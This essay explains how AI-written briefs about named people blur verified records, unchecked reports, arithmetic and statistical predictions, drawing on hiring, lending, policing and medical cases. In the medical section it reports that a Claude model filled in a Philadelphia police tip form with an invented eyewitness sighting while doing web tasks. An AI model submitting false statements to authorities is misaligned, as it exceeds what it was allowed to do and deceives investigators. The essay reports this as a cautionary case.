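# Separating verified facts from inference in AI advice about specific people

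## What an AI brief about a person contains

An AI brief about a person is a short text, often with a score or recommendation, that software writes for someone who must make a decision about a named individual. Recruiters use such briefs to choose whom to interview. Lenders, police officers and clinicians read similar texts before they approve a loan, make an arrest or change a treatment. A brief usually draws on a mix of material, which can include official registers, the person's own account, simple arithmetic, predictions from other people's data and, occasionally, a statement with no traceable source.

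Take a fictional applicant, Laura Bennett, who wants a job in a hospital pharmacy. The hospital's recruiting software gives the hiring manager six sentences about her:

> Her pharmacist's licence is active on the state register, checked today. She worked at Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023, according to her CV. A conviction exists under her name in another county. She has a 14-month employment gap, computed from the dates on her CV. She is likely to leave within a year, according to a model score. She left her last job after a conflict.

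Each of the six sentences makes a claim about a person, meaning one checkable statement about an identified individual. The support for these claims varies a great deal, even though the sentences all sound calm and read as if they belonged together.

### Sorting the six sentences

The sentence about Bennett's licence is based on a verified record. A record is a stored statement with an identifiable maker and date, in this case an entry by the state's pharmacy board. It is verified once someone has checked its source, that it refers to this person, and that it is current enough for the present use. Today's look-up checked all three for Bennett. The entry could still be false if a clerk typed the wrong status, or if the board suspended her this morning and has not yet updated the page. Today's look-up would also be too old to verify the same sentence in a brief written next spring.

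Her years at Harlow Pharmacy are a reported claim, which is something the person or someone else said that nobody has checked. It may well be true, and a call to Harlow might settle it.

The conviction is harder to classify. A court convicted someone named Laura Bennett, and the court file may be accurate, but nobody has established that she is the Laura Bennett who applied to the hospital. This is a record with an unresolved identity match, and a careless reader can easily mistake it for a verified record because the document is real. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an error that looks much like this one. According to the broadcaster CKOM, he claims that an AI-generated search summary falsely listed convictions against him for sexual assault and other offences. A First Nation near Halifax had cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary. It later apologized,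 blaming an AI-assisted search that "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you" (quoted in Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

The employment gap is a derived claim, one that follows from records by calculation or a fixed rule. Suppose Bennett wrote on her CV that she left Harlow at the end of March 2023 and started her next job at the beginning of June 2024. That makes a gap of fourteen months. But nobody has checked her dates or whether she left a short temporary job off the CV, so the gap could be false even though the arithmetic is right. The figure also doesn't show what she was doing in those months.

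"Likely to leave within a year" is a statistical inference, a claim about a person drawn from patterns in data about other people. It rests on a scoring model's finding that past employees with histories like hers often left early. No register could confirm it today because it concerns a future event that may not happen.

The remaining statement, about the conflict, is an unsupported claim because the software can show neither a source nor a method for it. If a letter from her former manager describing a quarrel turned up, the same statement would become a reported claim. These categories describe what the system can show for a statement at the time of use, not whether the statement is true, so the licence entry could be wrong and the story of the conflict right. A manager who has to act before finding out still has much better reason to rely on the licence entry.

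### How software produces such a text

A language model generates text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the preceding text. It cannot access a state register on its own, so developers connect it to other software. One component extracts jobs and dates from the CV, another queries the register or searches the web, and a separate scoring model returns a number, such as 0.71, for the chance of an early departure. The language model receives the register entry, the CV line and the 0.71 in the same form, as text, along with an instruction to write a brief, and it generates sentences that fit them. Nothing in this process requires every sentence to correspond to an item in the input. The model can add a phrase like "after a conflict" simply because it is a plausible thing to write about someone who changed jobs.

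Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe a working system of this type, which they ran on 64 real applicants for a programming job. It used GPT-4o, by now an old model. The software turns the CV, a coding exercise and screening answers into a structured profile, then searches LinkedIn, GitHub and social networks for matching accounts and compares what it finds with the CV. If it has substantial doubt about an account, it asks the candidate. It also looks for warning signs, among them inconsistent dates, vague phrasing, long employment gaps and a lack of public evidence for what the candidate wrote. At the end come a report on strengths and weaknesses and a single ranking score:

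S = β·T + (1 − β)·C − R

T is technical fit, C is "culture fit" (how well the candidate's materials match the company's stated values), R is a risk penalty, and all three lie between 0 and 1. The weight β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much technical fit counts relative to culture fit. With hypothetical values of β = 0.7, T = 0.8, C = 0.6 and R = 0.2, the score is 0.56 + 0.18 − 0.20 = 0.54. The score is the same whether the penalty comes from a proven false date or from fourteen months that the candidate spent caring for a parent. The accompanying report explains each deduction, so a recruiter can recover some of the difference by reading it, but not by sorting candidates by score.

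The system agreed with an experienced recruiter on 57 of the 64 applicants. That is a respectable figure for one job and one recruiter, but it measures agreement about whom to interview, not how many statements in the reports were true. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, makes the general point that when a system acts in several steps, success at the whole task can hide stale facts along the way.

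### Why fluent prose hides the differences

Some of the six sentences about Bennett still indicate their sources, with phrases such as "according to her CV" and "according to a model score". A request for a shorter version could easily produce this: "An actively licensed pharmacist with four years at Harlow, Bennett has a conviction in another county and a 14-month career gap, left her last job after a conflict and is likely to leave again within a year." This reads better than the original, but it presents the conviction as hers, and the word "again" makes the predicted departure look like part of a habit.

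Researchers have measured this kind of loss at several points in the process. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of models answering questions about documents, found that models took concerns a news article had attributed to a source and stated them as their own. The models seldom invented facts or numbers, but they omitted who was speaking, which readers need to know to judge whether to believe a claim.

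Storage can have the same effect. Some systems condense notes from earlier sessions into short statements, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces how this can turn a rumour about someone into a flat fact. Search software converts each sentence into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Versions of "Alice is an admin" with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.91 to 0.92 against a confident statement of the claim, about the same as a confident paraphrase at 0.90. A search for the fact will therefore return the rumour just as readily. The hedge could still be recovered from the numbers, so the study attributes its loss to the condensing step. Models handled hearsay worst of all the hedges, and only the strongest model tested largely avoided the problem.

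Even when the words "someone said" remain, a model may give them little weight. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models revised a probability after receiving new information, worded either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In six of seven set-ups, the second wording reduced the revision by only 2.0 to 5.4 points. In all seven, it also made models more likely to revise in the opposite direction, so they do not seem to be consistently discounting an unchecked source.

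The most detailed measurements are of how models change hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences without changing the meaning, then had another model judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. One rewrite attributed a radiology finding to COPD, a chronic lung disease, when the original report had called COPD only a possible cause. Across the scientific and medical tasks, the models changed the level of certainty in 30 to 49 percent of sentences on average, and most raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse, with one model raising the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. This matters when a brief passes through several programs before anyone reads it. When the researchers told the models to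 preserve certainty in the scientific sentences, the errors were more balanced between raising and lowering it, but around 40 percent of rewrites still changed it.

These figures call for some caution. The human judges who helped validate the method often disagreed about which text sounded surer, and when the models rewrote whole radiology reports, the rate fell to between 2 and 5 percent of sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have less room to substitute familiar, confident phrasing when a sentence describes a particular patient, and the same might hold for a particular job applicant. Even at 5 percent per sentence, a six-sentence brief has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one claim with altered certainty, if errors fall independently.

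One remedy is to store the origin of a claim separately from its wording, in a provenance tag, which is a machine-readable note of where the claim came from and how the system produced it. The tags in *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) show whether an answer came from the model's memory, a retrieved document, an inference or something the user said. The design's rules forbid presenting an inference as a plain assertion, however high its confidence. The design is clear, but the evidence for it is weak so far, because the test used a very small model and several of the planned checks failed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out a further need in hiring software. If a hospital waives a requirement for Bennett, the file should show a waiver, because the waiver changes the decision without changing her qualifications.

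An epistemic label is wording or a mark that shows the reader what kind of support a claim has and how strong it is, whereas a tag is for machines. A simple example of a label is "according to her CV". The UK's data-protection regulator wants organisations' records to make clear that a "statistically informed guess" is not a fact, according to Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*. If a label includes a number, the number needs to be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often claims at that confidence prove correct. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred employees a 70 percent chance of leaving, about seventy leave.

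### The same mixture in four settings

Two job applicants sued the recruiting-software company Eightfold AI in January 2026, in a pending American case about inferences much like the one about Bennett's departure. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the complaint alleges that the software inferred applicants' attitudes and intelligence, among other traits, and ranked them from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success" before any human review. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that it allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert". Eightfold disputes the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company's motion to dismiss describes a product that analyses information applicants themselves provide, for employers' internal use.

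A lender's brief might include a repayment history from a credit bureau, the income the borrower typed into a form, a debt-to-income ratio calculated from those two, and a predicted chance of default. Only the repayment history is backed by a record that the borrower did not supply.

In policing, the confusion of inference with fact can begin with a person's identity. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked her out. Police in neighbouring West Fargo described the result as "a potential suspect with similar features", which indicates only a resemblance, according to a CNN report on KEYT's website. Her case is one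 of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

Medical notes mix test results with patients' statements, calculated doses, risk scores and sometimes invented content. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false report of drug use in a medical letter. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, had added it. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that scribes also got drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 27 such products in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*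 (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, a much earlier model, on 100 emergency visits and found invented content in 42 percent of its summaries, though the average potential for harm was low.

A hospital manager who treats all six statements in Bennett's brief as facts may reject her because of someone else's conviction, or decline to train her because other people with similar CVs left early. Bennett may never learn why. The manager may also copy "left after a conflict" into the hospital's own file, with a name and date. The sentence then has an identifiable author, so it formally counts as a record, and the next system that searches the file will retrieve it as one.

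Checking the sources would prevent much of this, but readers often accept automated output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, lists this danger in its public record of an AI tool that summarises the evidence about each person referred to the service. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the entry, which warns of "undue reliance on AI generated summaries" and proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. About 16 caseworkers use the tool on some 1,200 cases a month, so each has three or four summaries a day to check against the source files.

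## What makes a record verified

A caseworker who compares an AI summary with the source file can catch a sentence the software invented. The comparison won't show whether the file itself is out of date, describes a different person or was wrong from the start. Records therefore need their own checks, and Laura Bennett's licence is a simple first case.

Today's look-up of the register entry covered three checks: that the source is authentic, that the entry belongs to this applicant and that it is current. The fourth check, also about the source, is whether the maker of the record was in a position to know what it states. This is easy to overlook with a licence, because the board grants and suspends licences itself and almost certainly knows about them. But an authentic record can come from someone who doesn't know the facts. A signed letter from Harlow Pharmacy about why Bennett left a later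 job elsewhere would be genuine but nearly worthless as evidence of the reason.

### What a label may assert

If all four checks succeed, the hiring manager knows that the state register lists Bennett's licence as active. This does not strictly establish that the licence is active, because the checks cover the record and its maker, and nobody has separately checked the fact it describes. The label "verified: licence active" therefore overstates what was checked. An accurate label would be "the state register lists her licence as active, checked today".

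How much this difference matters depends on the kind of fact. A licence is active because the board decided so, so the board's own register is unlikely to be wrong about it. Likewise, a conviction exists because a court entered it. The verdict is also strong evidence that the person committed the crime, but courts sometimes convict innocent people, so only the conviction should be labelled verified. An arrest record supports even less. It shows that the police arrested someone, which, as the criminal-records researcher Sarah Lageson told The Appeal, "doesn't mean there's evidence to support it".

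The long label is worth the extra words, even though a busy manager may well read it the same way as the short one. If the licence turns out to have lapsed, the long label lets the hospital see whether the register was wrong or the brief misreported it.

### One name, four people

The conviction in Bennett's brief has passed the first check but not the second. Suppose the court file gives only a name and a birth year, and four people in the area the software searched, including Bennett, share both. If one of the four is the convicted woman and nothing else makes any of them more likely than the others, the chance that she is Bennett is 1 in 4. The quality of the court file doesn't change this number. If the convicted woman might have come from outside the area, there are more candidates and the chance is lower.

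A further detail can change the picture a great deal, and the size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let n be the number of candidates. Let p be the chance that the detail in the file would agree with Bennett's if the file is hers, and q the chance that it would agree by coincidence if the file belongs to one of the others. When the detail agrees, the probability that the file is Bennett's is

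p / (p + (n − 1)·q)

and when it disagrees, the probability is

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (n − 1)·(1 − q)).

If courts record a full date of birth correctly 98 times in 100, p is 0.98. Another woman born in the same year has about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing Bennett's birthday, so q is 1/365. With four candidates, a matching date raises the probability from 25 percent to 99.2 percent. A different date lowers it to 0.7 percent, which leaves only the possibility that a clerk mistyped the date.

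An address is weaker evidence than a birth date because people move. Suppose the file gives the town where the convicted woman lived at the time, she has a 60 percent chance of still living there, and each other candidate has a 10 percent chance of living in any given town on the list. If Bennett lives in that town today, the probability rises to 67 percent. If she lives elsewhere, it falls to 13 percent, so a different address doesn't clear her the way a different birth date nearly does. Her past addresses would be more useful than her present one.

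Even a full date of birth can fail to identify someone when the search is wide enough. Suppose the software searches the whole country and finds 400 people with Bennett's name and birth year. Among the 399 others, on average slightly more than one will share her birthday. A matching date of birth therefore raises the probability that a record is hers to only 47 percent. A recruiter who saw the same name and date of birth would probably feel certain of the match, and would be wrong more than half the time.

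These figures depend on invented inputs, and the formula treats the four women as equally likely at the start, which is rarely quite right. If the pharmacy board checks for convictions before it renews a licence, Bennett's active licence is some evidence against the match. But the calculation does show that the brief can fairly state at the outset that a court in another county convicted someone with her name and birth year, that four people fit, and that nobody has established which of them it was. It would be fairer still to leave the sentence out until someone has asked Bennett or obtained the full court file.

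### Matching by name alone

The credit-reporting company TransUnion once sold an add-on that skipped nearly all of this. It checked a business's customers against the U.S. Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American businesses generally may not deal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only first and last names. If a customer's name matched one on the list, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report.

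In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple agreed a price, the dealer ran a credit check. An alert on Ramirez's report said that the "input name matches name" on a government database. A salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. He later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

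That alert accurately reported that Ramirez's name matched a name on the list, but nobody had checked whether Ramirez was the man listed, and the salesman assumed he was. A label can therefore follow the rule about asserting only what the record shows and still mislead if it doesn't state which checks were not done. The salesman would have learned much more from "Name match only; date of birth not compared."

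Ramirez sued under the federal law on consumer reports, on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to other businesses had suffered real harm to their reputations, but that the other 6,332 could not sue over alerts that had stayed in TransUnion's own files. Though this distinction may be a sensible limit on lawsuits, it is a poor guide for database design, because an alert that is harmless in storage can later go out in a report.

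Adding a date of birth helps, as the calculation suggests, but commercial background checks that use one still contain errors. In *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) compared the official state records of 101 people with two private-sector reports on each person, one from a provider regulated by federal law and one from an unregulated source. The regulated reports contained at least one false positive, such as a charge the person did not have, for 60 percent of the people, and the unregulated reports did for 50 percent. Omissions were more common. The regulated reports left out at least one real item for 90 percent of the people, and the unregulated reports did for 92 percent.

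The study took place in New Jersey, where official records link people to charges through fingerprints. Stewart explains in the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* that the private companies relied on names, aliases and birth dates. One participant had two drug convictions from decades ago. He had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a very long record, and the companies attached all of that man's charges to him, including attempted murder. The participant had struggled for years to find a decent job.

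Checks other than identity also failed. Some reports showed a charge but not how the case ended, so a reader could not tell a conviction from a dismissal. Such a report can come from an authentic court file about the right person and still be out of date. Reports that include expunged convictions, which a court has since ordered cleared from the person's record, are also out of date.

These percentages do not describe job applicants in general. Nearly everyone in the sample must have had a criminal record, because otherwise the reports could not have missed anything. The study also counted people with at least one error, not the share of entries that were wrong, and a longer record leaves more room for error. Still, the omissions matter even for briefs that contain no bad news. "No convictions found" is also a claim about a person, and it supports only the statement that a particular search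 of particular databases found nothing.

### Two people merged into one

Background-check companies at least start from a name in a court file, while software that writes its own summaries can add a name to a story that didn't include one.

A German doctor was a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. In August, a colleague alerted him to the results of a Google search for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers instead of listing links, had generated a text saying that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The software had apparently linked his name to events involving another former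 senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles it cited as sources did not mention the doctor's name.

If that explanation is right, the doctor merely fitted a description: a senior post, the same employer and a recent departure. Each of the four Laura Bennetts also fits a description. But a recruiter looking at a court file can see that it gives only a name and a birth year, while a reader of the AI answer had no sign of any matching.

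Google refused to remove the text when the doctor complained, and did not remove it after a formal warning from his lawyer. On 24 September 2026 the regional court in Aachen prohibited Google from repeating the claims, in an urgent order issued without hearing Google first (Löffel Abrar, *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*). The court relied on the doctor's sworn statement, and the judges also knew independently that the criminal case had concerned someone else (Pfitzer, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, 2026). They added that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have found the statements false if given the doctor's objections. That seems too optimistic, since a model may label a statement false merely because someone has complained about it.

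The earlier ruling on which the Aachen judges relied describes a better check. In May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided a case about a Google AI Overview that had accused a publishing house and its subsidiary of dubious business practices. The overview had mixed in information about unrelated firms. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to these firms, and the first page listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers at all. The judges pointed out that Google could at least have compared its text with the linked pages. This check requires tracing each sentence to its source, but not contacting the people who wrote the pages.

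Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a statement is not excused because readers could disprove it with further research, especially when it reads as complete in itself. ASIS International reported that Google announced in June it would appeal, and the Aachen order is also preliminary. By the time of the Munich judgment, the search engine had begun to show a different text that expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so the software could express the distinction once it had the right information.

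### Makers who could not know

In medicine, the patient's identity is often clear, and the problem is with the fourth check. An authentic hospital chart for the right patient may list "allergic to penicillin" only because a parent remembered a rash during a childhood infection and a nurse typed in what the parent said. Neither could tell whether the drug or the infection had caused the rash. In the terms used for Bennett's brief, the chart is a record of a reported claim.

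About 10 percent of people in the United States report a penicillin allergy, but clinically significant allergy is much rarer, according to *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*, a 2019 review by Shenoy, Macy and colleagues. Some allergy records were correct when made but are now out of date, since about 80 percent of people with the type of penicillin allergy that can cause immediate, dangerous reactions tolerate the drug again after ten years.

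The PALACE trial, which Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues published in 2023, tested such entries. It enrolled adults with a recorded penicillin allergy whose history suggested a low risk. Half received an oral dose of penicillin immediately, and the other half had skin tests first. Among the 377 people in the analysis, only two had an allergic reaction to the oral dose, one in each group. The result suggests that a large class of allergy entries is nearly always wrong about the patient's present condition. Doctors still can't ignore allergy entries, because the trial excluded people with worrying histories.

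A record has to be verified for a particular use. In an emergency, a doctor can sensibly avoid penicillin because of an unchecked allergy entry if another drug will work as well. But the same entry is a poor reason to give a patient a less effective antibiotic for months when a supervised test could show whether the patient is allergic.

A childhood allergy entry usually has some experience behind it, but an entry that a Philadelphia police system received in July 2026 had none. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that involved what the company called "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was a police site that asks the public for help with unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and offered to be contacted, according to ABC News' *Anthropic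 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid sending forms.

The tip was a real entry in that a clerk could have confirmed when it arrived (11:27 p.m. on 18 July), which website it came through and how it was worded. But it was not based on any witness, sighting or memory. Checking the police database would have verified only that the department had received a message. The text named nobody, yet a detective with a suspect in mind, or software preparing a brief about that suspect, could easily have turned it into "a witness saw a man of his description near the scene".

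That didn't happen, because the police system flagged the message as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so the flag is not evidence that the system successfully checked the content. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that the company also disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped first. Tip forms have always attracted pranks and mistaken witnesses, but now software can also produce a plausible sighting without anyone intending to deceive the police.

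### More than yes or no

Medical software already has a way to record that an entry is doubtful without deleting it. The standards organisation HL7 maintains FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records, which includes a field called verification status. For a diagnosis, the codes include:

- *unconfirmed*, when there is not enough evidence to treat the diagnosis as established;
- *provisional*, for a tentative diagnosis still under consideration;
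- *differential*, for one of several competing possibilities;
- *confirmed*, when the evidence is sufficient;
- *refuted*, when later evidence has ruled the diagnosis out;
- *entered in error*, when the entry should never have been there.

A separate field shows whether the condition is active or has resolved, so a record can show a confirmed allergy that has since gone away. A yes/no mark could only record that patient as never having had the allergy or as having it now.

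The *refuted* code is particularly useful in cases of mistaken identity. Suppose the court file gives a different date of birth from Bennett's. If the hospital deletes the conviction from her file, the next automated search will find the same court record and report it as new. If the file keeps the item with the status "refuted: different date of birth", the software can recognise it and leave it out. However, the word "conviction" then stays in the file of someone who has none, and software that condenses notes often drops qualifiers. FHIR partly addresses this by classing verification status as information that changes an entry's meaning, which receiving programs must not ignore. A recruiting system would need a similar rule, and should also hide refuted items from hiring managers.

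The medical codes would not be enough on their own for a brief like Bennett's. They record a clinician's judgement about whether the patient has the condition, but not which of the four checks anyone has carried out. A well-supported diagnosis filed in the wrong patient's chart remains *confirmed* until somebody notices and marks it as an error. The basic standard also lets senders submit a diagnosis with the field empty. An empty field should count as "unknown", but a hurried programmer may well treat it as "confirmed".

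### Whether anything is ever fully verified

A sceptic could reply that no record will ever pass, because each one relies on earlier documents that need the same four checks. The pharmacy board may have identified Bennett from her driving licence, the licensing office from her birth certificate, and the registrar from a form that somebody filled in at a hospital. Even Lageson and Stewart had to treat the official state records as correct in order to count the errors in the others.

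A record is verified here when someone has completed certain checks for a certain purpose, even though, as the sceptic says, there is always something further to check. How far the checks should go depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom. With four candidates and a matching date of birth, about 8 matches in 1,000 would still be wrong. That error rate may be low enough for deciding to ask Bennett about the conviction, since she would then have the chance to correct a mistake. It is too high for rejecting her without asking her, and a police officer should want much stronger evidence before making an arrest.

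The objection does apply to a bare tick or the single word "verified", because the reader cannot see how far the checking went. "Listed as active on the state register, matched by licence number, checked today" shows what was checked, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the look-up. If the recruiting software can't show which checks lie behind a tick, the manager should treat the ticked sentence as a claim, like the dates on Bennett's CV.

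## What a statistical inference says about one person

The manager can repeat the look-up of Bennett's licence and call Harlow Pharmacy to confirm her dates there, but has nobody to ask whether she is "likely to leave within a year". That claim is a statistical inference based on data about other people.

### Arithmetic, judgement and guesswork

A derived claim, such as Bennett's fourteen-month gap, must be true if the records behind it are right and complete, but a statistical inference can be false even when every input is correct. A model may have exact dates for her and every past employee and predict that she will leave soon, yet she may stay for ten years. If the software applies a fixed rule and prints "high risk" for every score above 0.6, the claim is still an inference because the score is an inference.

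A manager who interviews Bennett and decides she would soon be bored is also drawing on memories of other people the manager has seen as employees. This judgement can include details that no dataset contains, such as the house she has just bought near the hospital, but it has no stated comparison group or error rate. The statistician Dawid (2014) notes in *On Individual Risk* that assessing risk from very detailed personal information turns into "clinical judgment", in which doctors, lawyers and psychiatrists often have far more confidence than its results deserve. A brief should attribute a judgement to the person who made it, as it would any other reported claim.

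The hospital could also ask a general-purpose language model whether Bennett will leave, and the answer might again be "likely". Unless someone has compared such answers with actual departures, the software can't show a method behind this one, so the claim is unsupported. The model learned from a lot of text about people who change jobs, but nobody can tell the manager which people those were or how often the answers are wrong.

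### Claims about now and claims about later

Some statistical inferences are about the present. The face match that led to Angela Lipps's arrest was an inference about identity, and evidence of where she was at the time could have tested it. When software infers a tumour from a scan, a biopsy can confirm or refute the inference. For inferences like these, the brief should mention the check that nobody has done yet.

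A prediction is different because no record can verify it yet. In a year the payroll file will show whether Bennett stayed, but only if the hospital hires her. If the manager rejects her because of the prediction, nobody will find out whether it was right, and her case will be missing from the vendor's error statistics.

It may be hard to tell whether a prediction about someone came true, even afterward. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It predicts whether a released person will receive a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it within five years. A return to prison doesn't prove that the person reoffended, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their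 first term. To determine who had reoffended, Singh and Castillo had to turn the legal rules into an algorithm and correct it repeatedly with specialists from the justice department.

For a trait like "team player", there may be no outcome to check the inference against. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warns in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) that in such cases a system can look highly accurate when it merely reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled its test data.

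### What the flag is worth

Suppose the recruiting software flags every applicant who scores above a threshold as "likely to leave", and that 20 of every 100 applicants would leave within a year if hired (a base rate of 20 percent). The software flags 70 percent of the applicants who would leave (its sensitivity, or recall) and gives no flag to 80 percent of those who would stay (its specificity).

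| Per 100 applicants | Would leave | Would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The software flags 14 people correctly and 16 wrongly, so 14 of the 30 people it flags, or 47 percent, leave. Statisticians call this the flag's precision. A manager who hears that the flag "catches 70 percent of leavers" could easily think a flagged applicant has a 70 percent chance of leaving. The true figure is lower because there are four times as many stayers as leavers, so a modest error rate among stayers produces more false flags than correct ones.

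With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the precision is

s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)·(1 − b)).

The same flag is right about 16 percent of the time if only 5 percent of applicants would leave, and 70 percent of the time if 40 percent would. A vendor's figure from a supermarket chain with high turnover may therefore be badly wrong for a hospital pharmacy, even if the software makes errors at the same rates in both places. The vendor can also measure departures only among people who were hired, and its figures go out of date. The ICO suggests that if the skills a job requires are likely to change every two years, the employer should consider retraining its CV-scoring model at least that often.

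The flag is correct for 78 of the 100 applicants, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 80. The flag is still informative, since 47 percent of flagged applicants leave, compared with 9 percent of the others. It could help the hospital decide whom to ask about their plans. But "likely to leave" is a poor description of the flagged applicants, since more than half of them stay. A better description would be: "A model flagged her application. About 47 percent of the applicants it flags leave within a year, compared with 20 percent of all applicants."

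The brief should not state that Bennett will leave or wants to leave, and especially not that she is disloyal, because the data contain nothing about her intentions. It also should not present her score of 0.71 as a 71 percent chance unless someone has shown that the scores are calibrated. A precision of 95 percent would make the guess much better, but it is harder to say whether that would justify an unqualified claim about her.

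### Four groups, four scores

The calculation took the 20 percent base rate for granted, but that rate depends on the reference class, the group of people whose data the software uses to judge Bennett. The hospital might have these figures, all invented and all correct:

| Comparison group | Left within a year |
|---|---|
| All new staff | 20% |
| Pharmacists | 11% |
| People with an employment gap of over a year | 34% |
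| People who had stayed four years in an earlier job | 9% |

Bennett belongs to all four groups, so the hospital could look only at pharmacists with both a long gap and a four-year job behind them. If it has hired seven such people and two left, the rate is 29 percent, but one different decision would have made it 14 or 43 percent. If the hospital also matches on age, town and university, Bennett may be the only person left in the group. Dawid describes the same difficulty for a life insurer estimating the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. The insurer must either ignore some of what it knows about Sam or keep matching on more characteristics until only he is left.

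A person's own history doesn't resolve this. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One can estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both methods are reasonable, but they usually give different answers. The recruiter has the same choice between using Bennett's past job changes and using how often other pharmacists leave.

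In the Catalan prison data, 39 percent of the 17,542 releases that Singh and Castillo examined ended in reoffending. For a 40-year-old Spanish woman, the rate is 47 percent if she is compared with women, 37 percent with Spanish nationals and 36 percent with people aged 30 or over. An official could make her sound more or less dangerous by choosing among these figures, without saying anything false. In medicine, too, valid methods that use different risk factors can give one patient very different risks, according to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010).

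*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method that promises calibration for the groups they care about. That is good advice for a hospital planning next year's recruitment, since the hospital cares about the average over all its new staff. It helps Bennett much less, because she cares about people who took time off for the same reason she did, and the advice doesn't settle whether her choice of group or the hospital's should count. The brief should at least name the group it used.

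### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when the comparison group and data are fixed, the score depends on which model the vendor built. Models that are about equally accurate overall can give different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. It can arise because accuracy measures how many people a model gets wrong, not which ones. Two models that are each wrong about 20 of the same 100 applicants will disagree about 40 of them if their mistakes don't overlap.

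Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens. They built 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi that performed almost equally well on past cases. Each model adds up whole-number points for a prisoner's characteristics. They applied the models to 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91 percent of the people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent, although the points for the same characteristics were quite different from model to model.

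The disagreement was concentrated among the other 30 percent or so, mostly people whose scores were near the threshold. Since two models disagreed 9 percent of the time overall, they must have disagreed about 30 percent of the time within this group. The choice of model made no difference for most prisoners, but for more than 500 it could decide whether they counted as likely reoffenders.

Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that their predictions are right. They agreed largely because they made the same mistakes, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy for people who reoffended and for people who didn't) was only about 70 percent.

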